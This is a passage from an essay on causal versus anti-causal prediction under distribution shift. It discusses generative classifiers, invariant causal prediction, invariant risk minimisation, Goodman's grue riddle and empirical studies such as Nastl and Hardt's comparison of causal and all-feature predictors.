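The doctor can then report both doses, with a probability for each. But the probabilities depend on P(C), which ICM allows to vary between environments. If nine patients take 0.5 for every one who takes 1.5, a patient with a benefit of 0.5 has a 10% chance of having taken an overdose. In a hospital where the two doses are equally common, the chance is 50%.

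Requiring an exact match causes a further problem, because no rendering will match a real photograph in every pixel. A usable program therefore has to accept close matches, and an attacker can then look for an image that is close enough to renderings of two different objects.

### A conditional reading

The paper is most charitably read as advice about where to expect extrapolation if it is possible at all. Suppose that the same mechanism applies to familiar and unfamiliar causes, and that the training data are enough for a learner to find it. Then a model of P(E | C) will remain accurate when the causes change, whereas a model of P(C | E) may need relearning even though the mechanism is the same. Someone who accepts both suppositions has a reason to learn P(E | C) and then search for a cause that would produce the observed effect.

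This justification is conditional, and its strength depends on the evidence for the two suppositions. It is strong in one of the paper's own examples, the detection of gravitational waves from a pair of merging black holes. Physicists estimated the masses and spins of the black holes by simulating hundreds of thousands of combinations and comparing the results with the recorded signal. Nobody had observed such a merger before, but the equations came from general relativity, which had passed tests on planets, pulsars and light. For an image classifier, researchers usually have no comparable theory, and have to learn the causal model from the same images they would have used to train an ordinary classifier.

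### Generative classifiers

A generative classifier is a learned version of this proposal. An ordinary, or discriminative, classifier learns P(label | input) directly. A generative classifier learns P(input | label), the distribution of pictures for each label, such as "cat" or "dog", and then uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable label. If the label stands for the cause of the picture, the classifier has learned a model in the causal direction, from cause to effect.

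Early results were discouraging. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, proved that such a classifier can be almost perfect and still be easy to fool. Their proof relies on the fact that, in spaces with many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. In 1,000 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 has less than a billionth of the volume of a ball of radius 1.05. Suppose that nearly all examples of one class lie in the thin shell between the two balls, and a few lie inside the smaller ball. A model that spreads the class evenly over the larger ball will be almost right about the overall distribution but will give the smaller ball far too little probability, so it can assign points there to the other class. An attacker can then change the classifier's answer by moving an example inwards by the thickness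 of the shell, and the altered example is also more typical, according to the model, than the original.

In their experiments, one attack designed to avoid detection failed on every image of a handwritten digit and succeeded on every image in CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. The photographs contain so much detail that the label has very little effect on the probability the model assigns to them. The model even assigned a higher probability to a blend of two photographs than to either original.

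Generative models have improved a great deal since then. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compares modern generative classifiers with discriminative ones on five standard tests in which the training data contain shortcuts. In one, a classifier has to recognise blond hair after training on photographs that include very few blond men, so it can do well in training by treating maleness as a sign of dark hair. The figures below show each classifier's percentage accuracy on the group where it did worst or, for Camelyon, on images from a hospital that supplied no training data.

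| Test | Best discriminative method | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on misleading backgrounds) | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon (slides of cells) | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier did best on all five tests, though only narrowly on hair colour. On new data from the training distribution, it did better than an ordinary classifier on three tests and worse on two. Its accuracy on comments was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for the ordinary classifier.

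These results fit the advice of the 2018 paper, but the direction of causation may not explain them. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to the training signal. A discriminative classifier has little left to learn once a shortcut gives the right answer for most examples, whereas a generative one still has to model the whole input. The results on the comments are particularly hard to explain causally. People judged whether each comment was toxic after reading it, so the text caused the label, and the generative classifier did better on the worst group even though it learned the anti-causal direction.

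Li and colleagues also found in a simulation that the generative classifier's advantage depends on the data. They trained a generative and a discriminative classifier on data with one reliable feature, one shortcut and many irrelevant features. When the reliable feature was very reliable, the generative classifier made almost no use of the shortcut after 16 examples. When they made that feature four times noisier, the generative classifier did worse than the discriminative one, both on familiar data and under the shift. The causal direction, from label to features, was the same in both versions.

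Most of these tests also do not require strong generalisation. Blond men are rare in the training photographs but do appear there, so only their frequency changes, not the support. The new hospital is closer to a real test of extrapolation.

Results on adversarial examples are more modest. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports that classifiers built on the internal features of image generators gain some resistance to attack with little computation. They remain less accurate than the best networks trained specifically on adversarial examples, on both altered and unaltered images. Those networks are not guaranteed to resist all attacks either, since *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) warns that a model can pass the standard tests and still be vulnerable to kinds of attack that the tests leave out. Li and colleagues also cite earlier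 evidence that resistance to adversarial examples does not carry over to ordinary changes of environment. That evidence counts against treating both as the same failure of strong generalisation, as Kilbertus and colleagues did.

### Predicting causes in new environments

Other researchers have found conditions under which a model can predict causes directly from effects in a new environment, without searching. Saengkyongam, Gamella and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-causal domain generalization*, assume that the environment can shift the effects but not the cause. For example, different hospitals might use blood-pressure monitors that read high or low, although their patients are equally ill.

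If that is so, the average of C is the same in every environment, and a good model's average prediction should be the same too. The first of their two methods therefore chooses a linear model by minimising

average squared error + γ × variance of the average prediction across environments

The number γ sets how heavily the method penalises variation. The penalty is calculated from the effects alone, so the researchers can use unlabelled data from many hospitals even if only a few have recorded the right answers. They prove that the resulting model has the smallest worst-case error for a certain range of environments. In these environments, the effects may shift further than they did in training, by an amount that depends on γ, but only in directions in which they have already varied. The second method does the same for changes in how the effects vary around their averages.

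They tested the first method on a light tunnel, a laboratory device with coloured lamps and sensors. The task was to infer the brightness setting of one colour from six sensor readings while the experimenters changed the brightness of another. In environments left out of training, the method's errors were lower than or similar to those of the alternatives, and it helped most when few environments had labels. They tested the second method on 128 surgical patients, treating each as a separate environment. The task was to infer how much blood the heart pumped per beat from the shape of the blood-pressure wave. The method made smaller errors than the alternatives, especially for the patients who were hardest to predict, and followed changes over time about as well as ordinary regression did. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (2025) also claims that a different anti-causal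 method has a guarantee for new environments and gives better results than earlier methods on medical data.

So even when P(C | E) changes between environments, as it does under these assumptions, there can be good reason to expect a predictor of C from E to work in a new one. That reason depends on a different assumption about what stays the same, which can be false. If one hospital treats sicker patients than another, the average of C differs between them, and the penalty will push the model to ignore the difference. Saengkyongam and colleagues met this problem with the surgical patients, whose hearts differ in how much they normally pump, and dealt with it by predicting only each patient's departures from his or her own average. A doctor who wants the actual volume still has to measure the patient's baseline separately.

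## Whether data can show which relations are invariant

Every method so far has needed an assumption about which relations stay the same. An analyst with data from several environments can check some of these assumptions, because a relation that differs between two hospitals is not invariant across them. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have developed methods to search for relations that pass this check. It is harder to say why a relation that passes should also hold in an unobserved environment.

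### Testing every set of variables

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*, turned the invariance of Y's distribution given its direct causes into a way of finding those causes. They look for sets of variables whose relation to Y is the same in every environment. Their method, invariant causal prediction, works as follows:

1. List every set of measured variables other than Y, including the empty set.
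2. For each set, test whether its relation to Y is the same in all the environments, and reject the set if the test finds a difference.
3. Return the variables that belong to every surviving set.

In the linear version, "its relation to Y" means the regression slopes and the distribution of the errors. For the empty set, it means the distribution of Y.

The earlier hospital example had exposure (X₁), disease (Y) and a symptom (X₂ = *g*Y + noise). This version adds a second symptom, X₃ = Y + noise, whose noise also has variance 1 and is independent of everything else. Hospitals A and B differ only in *g*, which is 1 in A and 2 in B. Hospital C has *g* = 1, but the variance of exposure among its patients is 4 instead of 1. Suppose the analyst has unlimited data, so the tests make no mistakes. The table gives the best prediction of Y from some of the sets, with its mean squared error in brackets.

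| Variables used | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (2) | 0 (2) | 0 (5) |
| X₁ | X₁ (1) | X₁ (1) | X₁ (1) |
| X₂ | 0.67X₂ (0.67) | 0.44X₂ (0.22) | 0.83X₂ (0.83) |
| X₃ | 0.67X₃ (0.67) | 0.67X₃ (0.67) | 0.83X₃ (0.83) |
| X₁ and X₃ | (X₁ + X₃)/2 (0.5) | (X₁ + X₃)/2 (0.5) | (X₁ + X₃)/2 (0.5) |

With A and B alone, the tests reject every set that contains X₂. The other variables have the same joint distribution in both hospitals, so four sets remain: the empty set, {X₁}, {X₃} and {X₁, X₃}. No variable belongs to all four, so the method returns nothing. Adding hospital C eliminates the empty set, because severity varies more there, and {X₃}, because its slope is different there. Only X₁ belongs to both remaining sets, {X₁} and {X₁, X₃}, so the method correctly returns X₁.

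Peters and colleagues prove that if each test has a probability of at most α of rejecting a set whose relation to Y is invariant, then with probability at least 1 − α every variable the method returns is a direct cause of Y. The method returns only variables that belong to every set the tests do not reject. The tests reject the set of direct causes with probability at most α, and when they do not reject it, every returned variable belongs to that set.

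The analyst needs the relation between Y and its direct causes to be the same in every environment, but she doesn't need to know which variables differ between environments, or why. No environment can change Y's mechanism and, in the main version of the method, no hidden variable can affect both Y and its causes. Sometimes the data show that these assumptions are false. If she added to A, B and C a hospital where exposure protects against the disease, the tests would reject all eight sets. But she would find this out only after collecting data from that hospital.

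With high probability, the method makes no false discoveries, but it isn't guaranteed to discover anything. With a single environment, the empty set passes trivially, so the method identifies no causes. The search also takes a lot of computation when there are many variables, since 30 variables have more than a billion subsets.

### An effect that stayed invariant

The relation between Y and the pair {X₁, X₃} also passed every test, although X₃ is an effect of the disease. The method left X₃ out only because {X₁} alone passed as well. (X₁ + X₃)/2 predicts Y with half the error of X₁ alone in the data from the three hospitals.

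Either one could predict better at a fourth hospital. If the staff there record X₃ on a reversed scale, X₁ alone predicts better, as it did when the first symptom was reversed.

Suppose instead that the fourth hospital is a specialist clinic that serves the same population as A but admits only the 16% of patients with the highest X₃. Choosing patients by X₃ doesn't change how severe the disease is among those with the same exposure and the same X₃, so (X₁ + X₃)/2 keeps its error of 0.5. But many of the clinic's patients are sicker than their exposure would suggest, so a prediction from X₁ alone is too low by about 0.9 on average, and its error rises to about 1.5. The relation that uses only the cause therefore fails in the clinic, while the one that also uses an effect still holds, even though the disease works as before.

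If the analyst adds the clinic's data to those from A, B and C, only {X₁, X₃} passes the invariance test, so the method returns both X₁ and X₃, although X₃ is not a cause. This is consistent with the theorem. Peters and colleagues deliberately keep the word "causality" out of their main assumption, which is only that some set of variables has an invariant relation to Y, and the guarantee applies to whichever set that is. To conclude that this set consists of direct causes, the analyst must also assume that the environments arose from interventions on variables other than Y, and selecting patients by a symptom is not such an intervention.

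Peters and colleagues discuss a similar restriction for analysts who want to divide a single dataset into artificial environments. Their guarantee still applies if the analyst divides the data by a variable that Y does not affect, such as one that comes earlier in time. The analyst therefore needs some causal knowledge to choose the environments before the method can provide more, so the method cannot start from bare regularities. This is not an objection to the method, since Woodward had already conceded that people must assume some causal claims to test others.

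The data from A, B and C also cannot show which fourth hospital she will face. If she knew the causal diagram, she could work out that a new scale for X₃ would change one relation and selection by X₃ would change the other, but she would still have to find out whether either was going to happen.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant causal prediction needs measured variables that could be causes. In a photograph the only measured variables are pixels, which don't cause an animal to be a cow. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues tried to extend the idea to such data in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Their example is a classifier that has seen cows mostly in green pastures and camels mostly in deserts. It learns to recognise the landscape, so it fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country are on grass, compared with 90% in another. The difference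 suggests that grass is an unreliable sign of a cow, but researchers usually lose this information because they shuffle all their pictures together before training.

Invariant risk minimisation keeps the environments separate. It learns a representation, a function that turns the raw input into features, and a classifier that uses those features. It looks for the combination with the lowest total error in the training environments, on the condition that the same classifier is the best possible one for those features in every environment. Greenness fails this condition because the best weight to give it differs between the two countries.

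Enforcing this condition exactly is difficult, because for each candidate representation a computer would have to find the best classifier in every environment. The practical version lets the representation produce the prediction itself, multiplies that prediction by a number *w*, and fixes *w* at 1. Training then minimises the sum, over all the environments, of

error + λ × (slope of the error with respect to *w*, at *w* = 1)²

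If scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would reduce the error in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the predictor is penalised. λ sets the size of the penalty. In the hospital example, (X₁ + X₂)/2 is not penalised in A, where it is the best formula for those two variables. The formula's predictions are too large in B, where X₂ responds twice as strongly. The slope there is 2, so the penalty is 4λ.

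Neither X₁ alone nor (X₁ + X₃)/2 incurs a penalty in A, B or C. Of all the linear predictors that satisfy the condition in these three hospitals, (X₁ + X₃)/2 has the lowest total error, so invariant risk minimisation would choose it. Invariant causal prediction gave a more cautious result from the same data because it kept only the variables common to all the surviving sets. Invariant risk minimisation selects the most accurate invariant predictor, and it will rely on an effect if nothing in the training environments has disturbed that effect's mechanism.

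Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, a representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments if the training environments are varied enough. There must be more than *d* − *r* + *d*/*r* of them, where *d* is the number of inputs and *r* the number of independent features in the representation, and they must differ from one another in sufficiently independent ways. With 100 inputs and ten features, the theorem requires more than 100 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues admit that this is pessimistic and report that two were often enough in their experiments.

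In the theorem, "all environments" includes interventions on the other variables, however extreme, and limited changes in how noisy Y is. It excludes any change in the average value of Y given its direct causes. Like the minimax result for causal predictors, the theorem therefore gives no reason to expect Y's mechanism to persist. Elsewhere, the paper calls a correlation spurious when "we do not expect it to hold in the future". By that definition, past data alone cannot establish that a correlation is spurious.

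### Early failure results

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) soon showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that the method could fail badly. They analysed a model in which each input mixes invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, with environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. In the linear case, they prove that the method finds the best predictor based on the invariant features alone if there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, some predictor that also uses environmental features satisfies the method's condition and has a lower training error. Even a predictor that ignores the invariant features completely can satisfy the condition with a lower training error.

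This happens because unstable features can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose each photograph has a greenness score and a brightness score. In one country, pictures of cows are greener than pictures of camels by a certain amount, but no brighter. In another, they are brighter by the same amount, but no greener. Neither score alone predicts the label in both countries. Yet if the scores are equally noisy, their sum has the same relation to the label in both. A classifier that uses the sum satisfies the condition, then fails in a third country where the camels stand on bright grass. Training data from a country where pictures of cows are both greener and brighter would expose the problem. But with 1,000 features like these, more than 1,000 environments might be needed.

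The problem is worse when the features can be non-linear functions of the input. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features for inputs close to those in the training environments, and all the features everywhere else. It can agree with the ideal invariant predictor on all but a tiny fraction of the training data. In a simplified version of their theorem, with 1,000 environmental features and a suitable choice of what counts as close, that fraction is below one in ten trillion. But in a sufficiently different environment, it behaves almost exactly like a predictor trained in the ordinary way, and it can be wrong nearly every time if the correlations with the environmental features have reversed.

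That theorem shows that there is a bad predictor that scores almost perfectly on the practical objective, but not that training will find it. A learning method biased towards simple functions might never find such a contrived predictor. But then the bias towards simplicity, not the test of invariance, would protect the user.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that the practical version can miss the intended invariances even in simple problems, and then do worse than ordinary training. It also points out that relations that are exactly invariant in whole populations may not be in samples. If the true slope is 1 in two hospitals, an analyst with a few hundred patients from each might estimate 0.98 and 1.03. Unlike a statistical test, a method that requires the same classifier to be exactly optimal in both samples does not allow for differences of this size.

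Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026) later found the same weakness in a related approach. In *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, they added an invariance requirement to a training objective that rewards keeping the classes well separated. They proved that a representation built entirely on an unstable feature can meet this requirement in every training environment and still cause almost every example to be misclassified once the feature's correlation with the class reverses. This can happen even if every possible test input could also have occurred in training, so the failure is not only a problem of extrapolation.

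### What two more environments can identify

Under different assumptions, an analyst needs far fewer environments. Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, prove that one base environment and two auxiliary ones are enough to identify the whole causal diagram, regardless of the number of variables or the form of the mechanisms. This is consistent with the earlier results because here the analyst has measured the causal variables directly and does not need to extract them from pixels.

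In their framework, all the mechanisms are the same functions in every environment, and only the distributions of the noise terms differ. For one cause and one effect, the proof works roughly like this:

1. For each environment, take the logarithm of the joint probability density and work out how steeply it rises or falls as each variable changes.
2. Subtract the slopes in an auxiliary environment from those in the base environment. One term depends only on the mechanisms, so it is the same in both and cancels.
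3. Do this for both auxiliary environments and divide one set of differences by the other. For the effect, the remaining contribution of the mechanism cancels as well. The ratio then depends only on the effect's own noise, so it is independent of the cause.
4. For the cause, the ratio generally depends on both noise terms, so it is not independent of the effect.

The analyst can therefore tell the effect from the cause by testing which ratio is independent of the other variable. With more than two variables, she finds one that causes none of the others, removes it, and repeats the procedure.

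The theorem requires that no variable causes itself through a loop, that there are no hidden common causes, and that the sample is free of selection bias. Each combination of observed values must come from exactly one combination of noise values, and variables must not be independent by coincidence. The distribution of every noise term must also shift in the auxiliary environments, and a technical condition excludes pairs of shifts that are too closely aligned. Montagna and Locatello advise caution about assuming that there are no loops or hidden common causes, because the result depends heavily on these assumptions.

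Hospitals A, B and C do not meet the conditions, because B changes a mechanism and C changes the distribution of only one noise term. With data from three hospitals that did meet them, the analyst could learn that X₃ is an effect of the disease. This would improve on invariant causal prediction, which can leave X₃ out of its answer but cannot identify it as an effect. So far, the practical evidence comes only from simulated data. With up to 20 variables, the algorithm did much better than chance at putting the variables in causal order, while standard methods that use one environment did no better than chance.

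The theorem covers unseen environments only if they share the mechanisms of the observed ones, because Montagna and Locatello include this in their definition of an environment. They claim that an analyst who knows the causal diagram can generalise reliably to data produced by interventions on the same causal model. One of their motivating examples is a study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger, who compared New Jersey with Pennsylvania after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. The comparison assumes that the minimum wage affects employment in the same way in both states. Data from three states that share this mechanism might reveal the causal diagram, but they could not show that a fourth state shares the mechanism, or that New Jersey will still share it in ten years.

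### Goodman's riddle

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed what he called the new riddle of induction. He defined "grue" to apply to anything examined before some future time *t* if it is green, and to anything else if it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", but the two generalisations imply different colours for emeralds first examined after *t*. Assuming that observed regularities will continue doesn't favour either generalisation, because both describe observed regularities.

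Invariant relations face the same problem. Let exposure* equal exposure in hospitals A, B and C, and minus exposure in every other hospital. Then "severity equals exposure plus noise" and "severity equals exposure* plus noise" are both invariant across A, B and C. In the fourth hospital, the first relation implies that exposure harms patients, and the second implies that it protects them. An analyst who relies on whatever has been invariant so far cannot choose between the two relations. Unlike Beebee's "so far" hypothesis, which makes no predictions about new cases, the exposure* relation makes predictions as definite as those of the exposure relation.

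The definition of exposure* mentions particular hospitals, but this does not make it more artificial than exposure. Someone who started with exposure* would have to mention the same hospitals to define exposure, which is the same as exposure* in A, B and C, and minus exposure* elsewhere. Goodman made the same point about "grue". Someone who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before *t*, otherwise green) would have to mention *t* to define "green". Nor can an analyst rule out exposure* by saying that her meter measures exposure. The meter's readings in A, B and C fit both variables, so her claim is true there only if we have already decided which of the two to call a constant measurement.

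Goodman's own solution was to prefer "entrenched" words, meaning those that people have often used in successful predictions. This plausibly describes what people do, but a sceptic will ask why a word's past success is a reason to keep using it.

The problem with exposure* also arises in machine learning. The non-linear predictor that Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed has the same structure, since it follows one rule where there are data and another where there are none. A program that learns from examples also need not learn the rule that people would find natural. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) gives the example of a neural network that learns to add three-digit binary numbers perfectly but may fail on four-digit ones, because nothing in its training determines what it should do with them.

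Lopez-Paz, one of the inventors of invariant risk minimisation, still thinks invariance is a better sign of truth than probability is. He proposes judging a statement by whether it stays the same across relevant transformations of the environment, but he accepts that "agreement within the observed domain says nothing beyond it". "Relevant" has the same role here as in the uniformity principle. Someone who regards exposure* as the natural variable will disagree about what has stayed the same, so people must agree on some variables before invariance can settle which ones to use.

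### Varied environments as severe tests

Defenders of invariance can reply that a relation passes a harder test when it holds under very different conditions than when it is only repeated under similar ones. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo calls a test of a claim severe if it would very probably have shown the claim to be false, had it been false. A thousand more hospitals that differed only in *g* would not have ruled out the empty set or {X₃}, but adding hospital C ruled out both. Arjovsky and colleagues appeal to the same idea when they note that falling apples and orbiting planets obey the same equations, and take this as a sign that gravitation holds much more widely.

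This is a good reply, and better than any based only on a count of past cases. In favourable circumstances, an analyst can even quantify the evidence. Suppose she draws 59 environments at random from a large population, and a relation holds in all of them. If the relation failed in 5% or more of that population, the chance of this result would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. She can therefore reject the hypothesis that it fails that often, at the usual 5% significance level.

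But to apply this result to the next environment, she has to assume that environment comes from the same population as the others. This is the usual assumption of independent draws from one distribution, applied to hospitals instead of patients. The assumption is often doubtful because people don't choose new environments at random. A company may take a drug to a new country because doctors there treat the disease differently.

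Without random sampling, she can call a test severe only against particular ways of being wrong. Hospital C was a severe test of the idea that X₃ alone has an invariant relation to the disease. But none of the three hospitals tested the hypothesis that exposure first becomes protective in the fourth, because their data would have been the same if it were true. The same problem arises for the next environment, however many she adds.

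Lopez-Paz quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick's observation that Newton's theory is false but predicts successfully in domains where it closely matches relativity. Apples and planets differ enormously in size and distance, but they all move slowly compared with light. Many rivals of Newton's theory would have failed tests on these objects, but most of the tests could not have distinguished Newton's theory from relativity with the instruments of the time.

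The appeal to severe tests therefore needs the inductive premise that untried differences will not change the relation, or at least that the tests have covered the differences likely to matter. An inductive sceptic will not grant this premise, but someone who accepts other inductions can often support it with evidence. If toxicologists know of one antidote that reverses the effect of the toxin, the analyst can ask whether doctors at the fourth hospital prescribe it. She can also check how the hospital admits patients and what scale it uses for X₃. If the answers match those from A, B and C, she has good reason to predict the disease from X₁ and X₃ together, and she can say which discovery would make her stop using X₃.

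## What tests on real datasets found

A theorem shows that a causal predictor is the safest choice if the effects of the target may change without limit. It doesn't establish how much they change between real hospitals, regions or schools, so researchers have trained predictors in some environments and tested them in others.

In an influential early comparison, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used images to test methods designed for new environments, including invariant risk minimisation. No method systematically beat ordinary training, which pools all the data and minimises the average error. Gardner and colleagues found much the same for tabular data in 2023. Either the causal methods failed to find the causes, or finding them did not improve predictions.

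### Choosing the causes by hand

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, avoided this ambiguity by choosing the causes themselves. Their 16 prediction tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and each has its own change of environment, or "domain". In the diabetes task, for example, the models learn from white respondents to an American health survey and make predictions for respondents of other races.

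They sorted the features (the variables available for prediction) into groups, using published research and a medical practitioner's advice. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. The larger "arguably causal" group adds features that plausibly but not certainly affect the target, and features that may both affect the target and be affected by it. A feature is anti-causal if the target almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue.

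The diabetes task has 25 features, of which four are causal: education, sex, marital status and whether the person has ever smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The 17 arguably causal features include those four and others such as weight, diet and exercise, which affect the risk of diabetes but may also change after a diagnosis. Six features are anti-causal, including high blood pressure, heart disease and stroke. The remaining two, the state and the year of the survey, are in none of these groups.

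For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, including neural networks and combinations of many decision trees. They also tried five causal methods on the eight tasks that had enough separate training domains. They tested 50 settings of each method and kept the most accurate one on held-out data from the training domain, so they did not use the test domain to choose. They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison.

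They measured accuracy in both domains and the **shift gap**, which is accuracy in the test domain minus accuracy in the training domain. A model that is right about 88% of people in the training domain and 83% in the test domain has a shift gap of −5 percentage points. A gap closer to zero means that the model lost less accuracy between domains, but it doesn't mean that the model is good, since one that is right half the time in both domains has a gap of zero.

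### All the features did better

In all 16 tasks, predictors that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both domains, to within statistical error. Predictors that used the arguably causal features did at least as well in every task as those that used the smaller causal set, also to within error.

Nastl and Hardt plot their accuracies instead of listing them, so the table gives the approximate range shown in the plots for four tasks. The plots include each set of features and a constant predictor, which predicts the most common answer for everyone.

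| Task | Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy in training domain | Accuracy in test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | White respondents | Respondents of other races | 87–88% | 82.5–83.5% |
| Unemployment | People with a high-school diploma | People without one | 96.5–97.5% | 95–96% |
| High income | Eight regions of the United States | New England | 68–84% | 60–80% |
| Death in hospital | Patients with other insurance or none | Medicare patients | 90–96% | 87–89% |

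The income task is the most informative of the four because the best and worst predictors are about 20 points apart in New England. In the diabetes task, all the predictors are within about a point of one another. Predicting that nobody has diabetes is correct for 87% of the white respondents. The same prediction loses 4.7 points in the test domain because diabetes is more common there. A shift gap can therefore reflect a change in how common the target is, even if no relation between features and target has changed.

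Balanced accuracy avoids part of this problem by giving people with and without the disease equal weight. On that measure, giving everyone the same prediction scores 50%, and no choice of features raised the score for diabetes above about 56% in the survey's test domain. Nastl and Hardt report that their main findings hold on this measure too.

In seven of the 16 tasks, models trained on the causal features mostly just gave the most common answer. Models trained on all features lost significantly less accuracy than the causal models in seven tasks. The causal models lost less in only one, predicting death in hospital, because they predicted the same outcome for nearly everyone.

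Five tasks had anti-causal features. Used alone, these features did no better than a constant answer in the training domain, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the test domain. Yet adding them to the causal features improved test-domain accuracy in all five. Nastl and Hardt call this "astounding", but it could have a simple explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of people have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A risk factor that triples the odds raises the probability to 25%, and a symptom that multiplies them by five raises it to 36%. A yes-or-no predictor would still output no in either case. If someone has both, and each is independent evidence, the odds are 15 to 9 and the probability is about 63%, so the output changes to yes.

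The causal methods did not beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks. Invariant causal prediction was practical in six tasks. It rejected every set of variables it tested in four of them and found no causes in another. In the unemployment task it returned two variables, one of which was whether the person had worked in the previous week, which is a result of being unemployed. The four rejections are evidence that the method's main assumption was false in those tasks, although the income sample, with more than 100,000 people, was large enough to reveal differences too small to matter in practice.

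Nastl and Hardt checked whether mistakes in sorting the features could explain their results. They removed causal features one at a time, added features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random sets of features in each of 14 tasks. Only one task had sets that beat the full set of features. That task was to predict whether a pupil in an online learning program would answer a question correctly, and every better set left out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. The skill plainly affects whether the pupil answers correctly. But the mix of skills differed greatly between the training schools and the test schools, so the models may have seen too few examples of the skills that mattered in the test.

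### Why the theorem did not apply

Nastl and Hardt say that their findings "don't contradict the theory". They accept the minimax result but doubt that its assumptions are realistic for data like theirs.

One of the theorem's assumptions is that the predictor uses all the direct causes of the target. The causal features for income were age, sex, race and place of birth. Education, occupation and hours of work were only arguably causal, because income can affect all three. So the causal set leaves out some of the most important influences on income, while the larger set that includes the arguably causal features may contain effects of income. The theorem's guarantee therefore applies to neither set. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that both sets only approximate the true causes, but anyone using a causal predictor in practice will usually have to approximate them too.

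The theorem also assumes that the target's mechanism is the same everywhere. Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists rarely expect this. For example, smaller classes improved results much more in Tennessee than in California.

They also suggest why the all-features predictors did so well. If two domains differ only in how common each combination of features is, people with the same features have the same chance of a high income in both, so the best predictor in one domain is also the best in the other. This is also an invariance assumption, but about the target's relation to all the features together. It can hold even when the target's relation to the causes alone changes, as it did in the specialist clinic that chose patients by a symptom. Features that are not plausible causes can also be useful in a new region. In the income task, accuracy in New England fell noticeably when Nastl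 and Hardt removed a person's relationship to the head of the household, which probably reflects that person's social circumstances.

### The reply

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) defends causal theory by examining what changed between the domains. Machlanski and colleagues chose three tasks in which the all-features predictors had their largest leads: income, public health insurance and voting. After sorting the features and running their experiments, Nastl and Hardt had measured how much each feature's relation to the target differed between the training and test domains. Machlanski and colleagues compared these measurements with how Nastl and Hardt had sorted the features.

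Nastl and Hardt had classed race and place of birth as causal in the income task, and age and difficulties with vision and thinking as causal in the insurance task, but all of these features had large shifts. Many features outside the causal groups hardly shifted. A predictor using all the features could rely on those, so Machlanski and colleagues find its success unsurprising.

They conclude that the features had the wrong labels or that unmeasured variables confounded the relations. Both explanations are plausible, but there are others. The theorem is about the target's relation to all its direct causes together. The target's relation to any one cause can be unstable even when the mechanism stays the same. Suppose Y = A + B + noise, where A and B each have variance 1. A regression of Y on A alone has a slope of 1 if A and B are uncorrelated, but 1.5 if their correlation is 0.5. Similarly,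 the relation between place of birth and education might differ between New England and other regions.

The mechanism itself may also differ from place to place. For example, employers in one region may discriminate more by race than employers in another. Machlanski and colleagues treat the large shifts as contradicting the fact that "causal mechanisms should remain invariant across domains", but the tests were meant partly to find out whether mechanisms do remain invariant. If an unstable relation always counts as proof of a wrong label or a hidden variable, then mechanisms are invariant by definition, and nobody can know they have found one until they have seen the new domain. The baker who claimed to have found bread's power to nourish had the same difficulty.

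The reply also includes a synthetic test. Machlanski and colleagues generated data from the equation

*y* = *ax* + *s*(**b** · **r**) + noise

where *x* is the causal feature, **r** is a list of non-causal features, and *a* and **b** are fixed numbers. They set *s* to 1 in the training data and fitted linear regressions, one on *x* alone and one on *x* and **r**. When *s* stayed at 1 in the test data, the all-features predictor did better. When *s* changed to −1, which reverses the relation between **r** and *y*, the causal predictor won.

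Algebra gives the same result. Suppose the features in **r** are independent of *x* and of one another, with variance 1, and let B be the sum of the squares of the numbers in **b**. The causal predictor then has a mean squared error of 1 + B in both tests, while the all-features predictor has an error of 1 in the first and 1 + 4B in the second. The test therefore illustrates what a reversal would do, but doesn't measure how often reversals happen. The equation is also an odd choice because, if it is read as a mechanism, every feature in **r** is a direct cause of *y*. Changing *s* then changes *y*'s own mechanism, which the theorem rules out.

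Machlanski and colleagues are more persuasive about the quality of real data. Analysts rarely record every cause of a target, and they may measure some causes badly. For instance, whether someone has ever smoked 100 cigarettes is a crude measure of how much they have smoked. If the data record an effect of the target better than the target's causes, the effect can be the better predictor, even in a new domain.

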